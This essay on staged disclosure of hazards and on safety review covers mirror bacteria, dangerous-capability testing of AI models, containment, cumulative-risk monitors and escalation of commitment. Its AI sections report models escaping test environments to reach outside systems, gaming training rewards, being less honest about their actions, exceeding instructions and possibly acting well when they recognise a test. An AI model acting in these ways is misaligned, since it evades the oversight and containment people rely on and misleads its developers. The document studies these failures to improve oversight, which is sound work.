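The argument changes if one person with modest skills could build the hazard. The table compares three responses, using invented probabilities of a catastrophe over 30 years. In each sum, the first number is the chance that well-meaning people cause it by accident and the second is the chance that someone causes it on purpose. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because both could happen.

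| Hazard | Say nothing | Tell selected people privately | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, and well-meaning scientists are working towards it | 20 + 1 = 21% | 10 + 1 = 11% | 4 + 2 = 6% |
| Cheap, and no well-meaning scientist is working towards it | 1 + 2 = 3% | 1 + 3 = 4% | 1 + 15 = 16% |
| Cheap, and well-meaning scientists are working towards it | 20 + 5 = 25% | 10 + 7 = 17% | 4 + 20 = 24% |

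The first row is the kind of case the mirror group believed it faced. Publication is best there because it reaches people a private warning would miss, such as students choosing a subject and funders who have never heard of the problem. It remains best as long as the chance of deliberate harm after publication is no higher than 7%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the barriers being high.

In the second row, neither reason for publishing applies. Well-meaning scientists have nothing to avoid, and a malicious reader could use the information immediately. Telling selected people is slightly worse than silence in this example, but it would be better than silence if those people could build a defence. Someone who finds a software flaw can often publish it once the developers have patched it, but someone who finds a biological weakness may have to keep the details private for many years.

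The third row is the hardest because well-meaning scientists still need to know, but publication would also inform people who could act on the information at once. With these numbers, a private warning to the laboratories nearest the danger does best. Funders could also refuse a broad class of projects without explaining which one worries them. This would block some harmless work, and scientists might not respect a rule without knowing the reason for it. They might also guess the reason, so the class has to be broad enough to hide it.

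Staged disclosure is also riskier when a hazard is easy to exploit. AI developers who release a model in stages can sometimes withdraw access later, but nobody can withdraw an explanation. If information about mirror bacteria had leaked early, a malicious person would still have needed years of work by many scientists to use it. But one careless person in the first private circle could cause the whole harm when the hazard is easy to exploit, so even that circle may be too large.

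### Objections to publishing early and to keeping quiet

George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 signatories, casts some doubt on the claim that the barriers are high. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work and "run with it". The article he signed put the capability at least a decade away. Both could be true, since a person could start now and still need that long. If the barriers are much lower than the group thought, publishing the warning was more dangerous. But staying silent would also have given the public less protection, because the science was already in print and well-meaning laboratories would have been closer to making the organism by accident.

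Others think the warning came too early, or was wrong. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and wouldn't survive well. He was also unconvinced by an alarm so far ahead of any threat. If he is right about the biology, scientists have postponed a project with limited benefits and can return to it. The harm would be greater if the warning also discouraged useful work on mirror molecules, as some people in medicine and biotechnology fear. Adamala and colleagues tried to limit this harm by recommending no new restrictions on many related technologies.

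Secrecy can also fail when the people who know about a danger don't act on it. In 2018 the world learned that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Kofler (2019) writes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that He Jiankui had told several scientists about his plans beforehand. They felt uneasy, but none of them acted in time, and some later defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. A private circle therefore needs a named person who must act, and an agreed condition for telling someone who can intervene.

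A closed group can also make decisions that affect everyone. When scientists met privately to discuss synthesising a human genome, the ethicist Laurie Zoloth objected to discussing such an enormous step "only behind closed doors". The Scientist's *Secret Genome Meeting* reports that she and the bioengineer Drew Endy published their disapproval. Endy later signed the mirror warning, which also began in private. His two positions are compatible if the private stage is temporary and the public can still influence the decision afterwards.

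The mirror inquiry stayed private for at least 34 months after Esvelt's talk with Relman. That delay was acceptable for an organism at least a decade away, but it could be disastrous for something a laboratory might finish next year. A group that starts in private should therefore set a date for reconsidering secrecy, based on how soon someone else could create the hazard. If its members still want secrecy then, they should have to get the agreement of someone who wasn't part of the original decision.

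## Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities in steps

AI developers have to decide what to keep secret, and for how long, each time they test a powerful model. The tests measure whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or make a weapon. If the model does well, the testers have information they may not want to spread.

### What a test can give away

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four kinds of hazardous information that these tests can create:

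- **Results.** A result may show that a new kind of attack is possible, which is an idea hazard. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, when the mere fact that one could be built was reputedly the secret most worth having.
- **Test materials.** A set of questions that measures a dangerous skill can also help to teach it, because somebody else could train a model on it.
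- **Elicitation techniques.** Testers look for prompts and extra training that bring out everything a model can do. The same techniques may work on similar models.
- **The models themselves.** Researchers sometimes train a model to be dangerous in order to study it. If the training takes original research, Shevlane and colleagues compare it to gain-of-function work on viruses.

A test meant to measure an AI system's skill can also produce hazardous information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of its model GPT-6 Astra on software flaws that other people had already disclosed. During the test, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws that criminals could have exploited. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the people who maintain the software.

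Outsiders seldom need more than a summary of a result. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers should tell one another when a model passes certain high thresholds and wait until release to share more. A rival that saw detailed scores might learn that it was behind and cut back on safety to catch up.

Secrecy also keeps the tests useful, since a model that has seen the questions in training can pass without having the skill. Astra scored 100% on a public test of cyber skills, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before and built a private version from more recent flaws. But outsiders have to trust the developer's account of private tests.

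### From written questions to trials with people

Developers usually start with the cheapest tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It puts low-cost preliminary tests first and the thresholds for hazardous capabilities later. The table gives a reasonable rule for moving from one kind of test to the next.

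| Test | What it measures | Result that justifies the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | It scores close to specialists or above them |
| Tasks that experts set and judge | Whether it can do the work, or give advice that an expert would accept | Experts find no errors that would defeat a user, and the developer still doesn't know which safeguards it needs |
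| Trials with people | Whether users achieve more with the model than without it | None, since this is the most realistic test |

A low score early on is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide someone through the lab work, while a model that answers them all may still be little help in the lab. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately behave well. Developers should therefore repeat a reassuring test when better techniques appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

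The later tests are more expensive and can be more hazardous, because a trial may teach real skills to the people who take part. A developer can skip a later test if its decision is already clear. After automated tests and assessments led by experts, OpenAI concluded that Astra needed its strictest safeguards. Trials with people are much more valuable in biology, where somebody has to do the laboratory work, than in cybersecurity, where a model can do much of the work itself and experts can watch it succeed or fail.

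### What 153 novices achieved

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a proxy for a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would have got from them.

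The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These figures don't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

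They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis chosen after seeing the data. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large help, but the estimated chance of some benefit is about 85%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI considered AI less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

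The trial was useful evidence for a developer judging in 2025 how much its models helped untrained people. It makes a very large average benefit unlikely and suggests that high scores on written tests had made the danger seem greater than it was. But the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

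The trial by Hong and colleagues can't settle how dangerous newer models are. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skill with them are all improving. The trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. In 2026, OpenAI had the successor to Astra ready for testing within a month of Astra's release. If developers waited for a trial of every model, each result would describe a model they had already replaced.

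Occasional trials are better used to interpret the results of cheaper written and expert-judged tests. The trial of the 2025 models offers some reassurance about a new model that does about as well as they did on those tests. It offers very little about a model that does far better, and the developer should assume that such a model provides a larger benefit until someone runs another trial.

Before Hong and colleagues published their results, a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the companies whose AI systems were tested had helped to found.

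### Training and release as steps

Testing is useful only if it can change what a developer does next. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing smaller or earlier models before a large training run, then the new model at regular intervals during training. After a worrying result, the developer can study the cause, change the training, train a weaker model instead or pause. They advise companies not to promise release dates, because that makes it harder to pause. They also recommend releasing a model gradually, giving more people access as evidence of its safety builds up.

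OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In February it released only a small version with about 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But people could download and keep each version, so OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of these steps. In August, two outside researchers also announced that they had built a comparable model.

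Developers can now keep a model on their own servers and cut off access if something goes wrong. Training is also easier to reverse than most hazardous research. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that one of its Claude models was learning to game the scoring of its tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company returned to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. Restoring an earlier copy removes what the model has learned since then, but not what its developers have learned.

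OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the lower one, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well, so training is a step that requires a review too.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might reach that threshold in cybersecurity. It was already dealing with a July incident in which AI agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company held back its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to check the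 model's behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating four days later.

This was fully stepwise engagement because the small runs could have shown that the large one was unsafe. OpenAI also planned a gradual release, offering Astra widely but limiting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest users included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme.

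The limit on access to Astra's advanced abilities was sensible, because Astra's refusals were not enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has filters and monitors in addition to the refusals, but an attacker without access to the advanced abilities can't make those attempts at all. The rule for widening access was much weaker than the rule for resuming training. OpenAI said it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", which nobody outside the company can check.

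OpenAI has also used its own staff as an early group of users. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets a general policy that models move from isolated research to internal use and then to outside users, and that each move requires a safety review.

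### Checking the container before the step

Reviewing a step afterward helps little if the step has already reached systems outside the test. In 2026, several tests that developers believed to be isolated reached real systems. In three cases that Anthropic reported in July, an outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

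Nobody noticed these incidents for months. Anthropic says the earliest took place in April, and that it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, at least twelve weeks later. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

OpenAI had monitored internal use and its main training runs more closely than tests. Anthropic concluded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and that it had relied mostly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Yet testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use.

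Testers should check containment before each step. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations after asking its partners to verify before each one that the test environment is isolated. The partners should first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to go outside the environment. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic also wants testers to instruct the model not to do something, such as use the internet, rather than assure it that it can't.

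Such a check is very useful because one mistake exposes every run in that environment. Suppose 2% of test environments are open by accident and a developer uses 50 environments. The chance that at least one is open is about 64%. A check that catches nine in ten of these mistakes lowers it to about 10%, regardless of how many runs follow. In the one-review model, an open environment can raise the early harm h almost to the full harm H, which leaves little for the review to prevent.

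A check won't catch everything. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its isolation, a model in training found a gap in it and obtained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now cut off further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which seems reasonable when a test could harm people who never agreed to take part in it.

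### Reviewing oneself under commercial pressure

In almost all these cases the developer decided for itself whether to stop and when to resume, and companies have strong reasons to carry on. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before OpenAI's models broke out of them. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but its account of what followed rests on people it didn't name. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, reports a similar complaint from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little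 room for care.

Competition also weakens promises to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic based its argument on what would happen if one developer paused while others continued.

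Even so, self-review has stopped some work. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after tests showed that it was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is better evidence that internal review can work than the summer's pauses, most of which came after something had already gone wrong, because here the review found the problem before release. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents.

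Reviewers can also miss a danger that their tools have found. In the spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. It later found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Pressure from managers also reduces the share of dangerous work that stops. If internal reviewers recognise 90% of dangers but managers overrule them a third of the time, only 60% of dangerous work stops, which is below the 65% needed to justify starting in the earlier example.

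One internal remedy is to make the developer argue for safety in writing before it continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, since AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

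According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. This is a good rule because it doesn't require anyone to be brave enough to stop the run. The vetoes are a limited safeguard because the managers work for the same company and read the same evidence.

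Bringing in outsiders is the stronger reply to the objection. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether models could work against their developers without the safeguards detecting it.

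In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI decides what each group of evaluators needs to see, whereas an employee can come across a problem nobody thought to look for. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. So an evaluator who heard the warnings that the New York Times reported might be able to tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

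The evaluators' role is also only advisory. Under the November policy, OpenAI's own safety group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The new arrangement makes it harder to hide a bad review, which should make managers more careful, but it can't yet stop a training run. Anthropic said in August that it planned to have METR independently review its incidents.

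Shared rules could reduce the pressure on all developers at once. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. According to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed that every company must show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI does not specify who would enforce this. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, so for now a limit based on such figures would depend on developers reporting them accurately.

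## Steps that pass review singly and do harm together

Even honest reviewers with accurate figures can miss harm if they look only at the latest step. Ten steps can each deserve approval and still lead to a result that nobody would have agreed to at the start. The findings may be hazardous in combination, the standard for approval may slip a little each time, or people who have spent months on the work may find it too hard to stop.

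### Harmless pieces that combine

Suppose reviewers approve any step that adds less than 1 percentage point to the risk of misuse, and a team takes ten steps that add 0.8 points each. The reviewers approve every step, but together the steps add 8 points, an increase they would have refused in a single step. This can happen even if nobody divided the work to get it approved.

Adding up the danger of each step can still understate the total, because many harms require several pieces of knowledge at once. Suppose a harmful method has five parts, and a malicious person has an independent 30% chance of working out each unpublished part.

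| Parts already published | Chance that the person completes the method |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| One | 0.8% |
| Two | 2.7% |
| Three | 9% |
| Four | 30% |
| Five | 100% |

A reviewer who assesses each part as if the other four were still secret will calculate that publishing it raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8%. All five parts then pass the 1-point rule, and the five increases add up to less than 3 points. But anyone who reads all five is certain to succeed. A reviewer who considers what the team has already published would refuse the second part, because it adds 1.9 points.

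Reviewers should suspect accumulation if the scores keep falling just below the limit, or if a step draws on the results of several earlier ones. A review form with space for only the latest step is another bad sign. Reviewers can quickly test for this by asking the investigator what a stranger could do with all of the project's results together. If the investigator doesn't know, nobody has assessed the cumulative risk.

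The remedy is to ask that question before every step, counting the result the team expects and anything useful that other people have published. The team also needs a limit for the total. With a limit of 3 points, a team taking steps of 0.8 points would have to stop after the third, because a fourth would bring the total to 3.2. The limit should apply to the subject, not the project. Otherwise, a team could reset its total by renaming the next stage, and two teams in the same institution could each use the full limit.

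A reviewer who knows the details of every step could leak them all. A log of general conclusions reduces this risk, because the reviewer can read the log at each review and open the restricted details only if two results look as if they might be harmful together.

### A running record of risk in AI research

AI research agents take many small steps in quick succession, so a person can't easily review each one. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a running record of risk as an agent comes up with an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. The software builds on an earlier system, SafeScientist, which checks each stage separately and doesn't pass a warning about the idea to the stage that runs the experiments.

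SciTrace makes two additions. At every stage, the AI model receives all the earlier warnings along with the new work, and rates the risk on five levels from "safe" to "block". The model also runs a check each time the agent tries to use a tool, such as a database or a simulation. It looks at all the earlier tool uses and judges whether the underlying request is harmful, whether the new use is safe by itself, and whether it would complete a dangerous sequence. SciTrace turns the answers into a score, then allows, changes or blocks the use. If it changes or blocks the use, it also suggests a safer way to continue.

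Swaminathan and colleagues tested both systems on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky use of tools, in six scientific fields and with four AI models. The share of safe tool uses rose from about 79% with SafeScientist to 93% with SciTrace, an average gain of 14.3 percentage points. Unsafe uses fell by about two-thirds, and research quality did not decline.

The most direct test of accumulation used one of the four models. In 80 tasks, SafeScientist had approved every tool use, but a separate AI judge rated the whole sequence unsafe. Some of these sequences had only two steps. SciTrace flagged 63 of the 80 (78.8%) before the agent completed them. It caught 83% in biology and medicine but only 64% in information science, perhaps because Swaminathan and colleagues designed it mainly for hazards that involve making something physical.

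They also tried each addition separately on the same model.

| Version | Safe tool uses | Risky tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| With the running record of warnings | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| With the check of all earlier tool uses | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| With both (SciTrace) | 92.5% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement in tool use came from looking at the whole history. Passing warnings along helped the agent reject risky tasks, but on its own it made little difference to tool use, perhaps partly because SciTrace's record keeps the highest risk level so far and raises it only when certain pairs of hazards occur together. Ten low-risk findings still count as low-risk unless the model rates a later one more severely. Such a record could easily miss the ten steps of 0.8 points. Human reviewers should likewise reread what the team has done and not rely on the score from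 the last review.

SciTrace has not yet been shown to work well in ordinary research. Every task in the test was risky, so the test could not measure how often SciTrace flags safe work. Suppose one sequence in 100 is dangerous, and SciTrace flags 79% of dangerous sequences and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 sequences, it would flag about eight dangerous ones and 50 safe ones. People who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

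The judge is another weakness. In an informal check of 60 tasks, its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62). SciTrace also uses the same model to do the research and to check it, so the check may miss a danger that the research missed. A flag doesn't guarantee safety either. After SciTrace changed one sequence, the judge gave it only 3 out of 5 for safety. The extra checks made each run 37% to 44% slower, adding about a minute at most.

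Judging each message alone has the same weakness in conversations with AI systems. Swaminathan and colleagues found that a monitor with a memory of earlier messages resisted far more attempts to steer a discussion towards harm.

### A standard that moves

A reviewer without an absolute scale for hazard tends to compare each proposal with the last one that passed. If each step may be 20% more hazardous than the one before, the permitted hazard doubles after four increases and reaches 6.2 times the starting level after ten. Ten increases of 10% still multiply it by 2.6. Because each increase is small, reviewers may not notice that the standard has changed.

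The best-known study of this process is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to trace how engineers and managers had come to accept damage to these rings.

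The designers of the space shuttle's boosters assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved further flights. When later flights caused more damage, the engineers analysed it each time, decided that the joint would hold, and came to expect similar damage on the next flight. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them to prove their case, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

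Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, including holding formal reviews before each flight, and that those reviews had gradually made the damage seem normal. Many people had believed instead that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the disaster. Schedule pressure still mattered, because it made each small concession more attractive.

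Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected to one argument for flying. Some people at NASA had reasoned that because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure, it had a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended any erosion, so Feynman took the erosion as a sign that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood the joint.

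Past success is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle programme completed 24 flights safely before the Challenger disaster on the 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%. Ten uneventful research steps are even weaker evidence, because a team would get through all ten about 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance of causing a disaster. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per step, a team would need about 300 uneventful steps, assuming that all the steps were equally dangerous. If each step is more hazardous than the last, the earlier steps are even weaker evidence that the next will be safe. Some of the harm from a leak or a publication may also take years to appear, so a team may count a step as uneventful when it wasn't.

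Vaughan studied one organisation, which she chose because its decisions ended in disaster. Her study can't show how often accepted deviations lead to harm, and some deviations are reasonable responses to better information. But it describes in unusual detail how an organisation comes to accept deviations, and a laboratory or an AI developer that holds regular reviews could come to accept them in the same way.

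Drift often shows in how a team justifies a step. One warning sign is the argument that a step goes only slightly further than the last one. Another is an exception the team has requested so often that reviewers now grant it without discussion. To check for drift, a reviewer can reread the papers from the first review and ask whether the people who approved the project would have approved the current proposal at the start.

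The remedy is for the team and its reviewers to write down, before the first step, the most hazardous step they would accept, and to compare every later proposal with that limit. They may have good reasons to change the limit, such as a new study showing that the danger is smaller than they feared, but the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far should not be enough. They should make any change openly, in a separate decision that someone outside the team approves. When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, it did so in a published policy, so outsiders could at least see the change and object.

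A limit on total risk and a fixed baseline catch different projects. In the next table, the first step of an invented project adds 0.4 points of misuse risk, and each later step adds 20% more than the one before. For simplicity, the total is the sum of the steps' risks.

| Step | Risk added | Total so far | Compared with the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 points | 0.40 points | 1.0 times |
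| 2 | 0.48 points | 0.88 points | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 0.58 points | 1.46 points | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 0.69 points | 2.15 points | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 0.83 points | 2.98 points | 2.1 times |
| 6 | 0.995 points | 3.97 points | 2.5 times |

All six steps pass a rule that allows less than 1 point per step. A total limit of 3 points stops the project before step 6. A baseline that forbids any step more than twice as hazardous as the first stops it before step 5. If every step had stayed at 0.4 points, the baseline would never have stopped the project, but the total limit would have stopped it after seven steps.

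### The pull of work already done

At step 5, the team in this example has completed four successful steps and is only slightly over its limit. Many teams would ask for an exception. Psychologists and management researchers call the tendency to continue with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment".

A team that is nearly finished has one good reason to continue, which is that little work remains before it gets the whole benefit. The effort already spent is a bad reason, because stopping doesn't bring it back. Suppose a project has eight steps that each take 1 unit of effort. On the same scale, the finished work is worth 10 units if the subject is safe, and finishing does 200 units of harm if it is dangerous. At the start, finishing is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. When one step remains, the team can accept a chance of up to about 4%. A reviewer should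 therefore expect a sensible team to tolerate somewhat more danger near the end, but in this example the small amount of work left doesn't justify continuing at 10%.

The best evidence about commitment comes from experiments on whether business people will drop a failing product. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) asked 285 people from executive MBA programmes to decide at three reviews whether to continue an imaginary project to develop a car-safety product. About half had chosen which product to develop, and the others took over a project someone else had started. Everyone received the same forecasts, which fell further below the company's targets at each review, so the right decision was to stop.

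At the first review, 84.4% of those who had started the project continued it, compared with 69.4% of those who had taken it over. At the second review, 43.3% continued when Schmidt had described the product as highly innovative, compared with 29.6% when he had described it as less innovative. By the third review, neither difference was significant. *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), which Schmidt wrote with his dissertation supervisor, the marketing scholar Roger Calantone, found a similar effect of novelty. The two studies are not fully independent evidence, since they share their authors and much of their design.

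In Schmidt's experiment, the share who continued fell from about 77% at the first review to about 36% at the second, which doesn't support a simple theory that people become more committed with every step. But the forecasts were also getting worse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of past effort from that of bad news. It does show that who started a project and how exciting it is can affect the decision to continue, though neither should. The credibility of the information's source made no difference, so a report from a famous expert may not change a committed team's mind.

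In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) investigated why people continue with failing projects. Their participants, mostly MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, considered whether a hypothetical company should spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved truck valve. The forecasts were good. Two years later, the valve had sold badly because of an uncorrectable production fault, and the company could earn more by selling the machinery than by continuing. Of the 130 participants who supported the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have, 68 chose to continue.

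Some participants had made the launch decision themselves and stood to gain a promotion if the valve succeeded. Others had only given their boss an anonymous opinion and had spent the two years on a different project. The first group was more likely to continue, but the remaining effect of responsibility was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about the product. People's optimism at the start mattered most. Optimists interpreted the new figures too favourably, even if they had no responsibility for the launch.

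They also gave a figure more weight when it came out better than they had expected and less when it came out worse, although nothing they had learned justified the change. A reviewer can look for the same sign in hazardous research. If a team named a test as the most important measure of danger, then calls it minor after a bad result, commitment is a likely explanation. Another sign is a plan in which the team describes how much work it has done but not what the next step would add.

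### How far managers resemble researchers

The bad news in these experiments was that a product was failing, whereas in hazardous research it may be that the work is succeeding. For example, a dangerous new ability found in an AI model may be both a publishable discovery and a worrying safety result. None of the experiments tested that situation, but there is little reason to expect people to find it easier to stop. Investigators also bear less of the harm from a mistake than a company that keeps a failing valve does.

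Some differences point the other way. The participants were making decisions on paper, with no real consequences, and business people may think less about harm to the public than scientists do. The synthetic biologists working on mirror cells gave up years of work after people from other fields showed them the danger, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes persuade committed researchers to stop.

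We can therefore infer little about laboratories from the percentages themselves, but they show why it is risky to assume that people will act on a clear warning. In the valve experiment, only 48% of participants stopped, although stopping was plainly the better choice according to the figures.

### Stopping rules and new reviewers

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to help senior executives abandon a failing product. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that between 45% and 100% of the executives continued, depending on the condition. When Boulding and colleagues gave 20 academic experts the financial information for the later decision, all 20 would have stopped. Even in the control group of executives that served as the benchmark, 14 of 41 continued.

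| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Better information | Little improvement |
| A stopping rule that the executives wrote themselves at launch | Little improvement |
| A stopping rule that the executives received ready-made and accepted at launch | One of the two best remedies |
| A new person to make the later decision | The other, and slightly better |

The valve experiment suggests that better information did so little partly because people who start out optimistic interpret new figures too favourably. None of the remedies brought the tendency to continue down to the control group's level.

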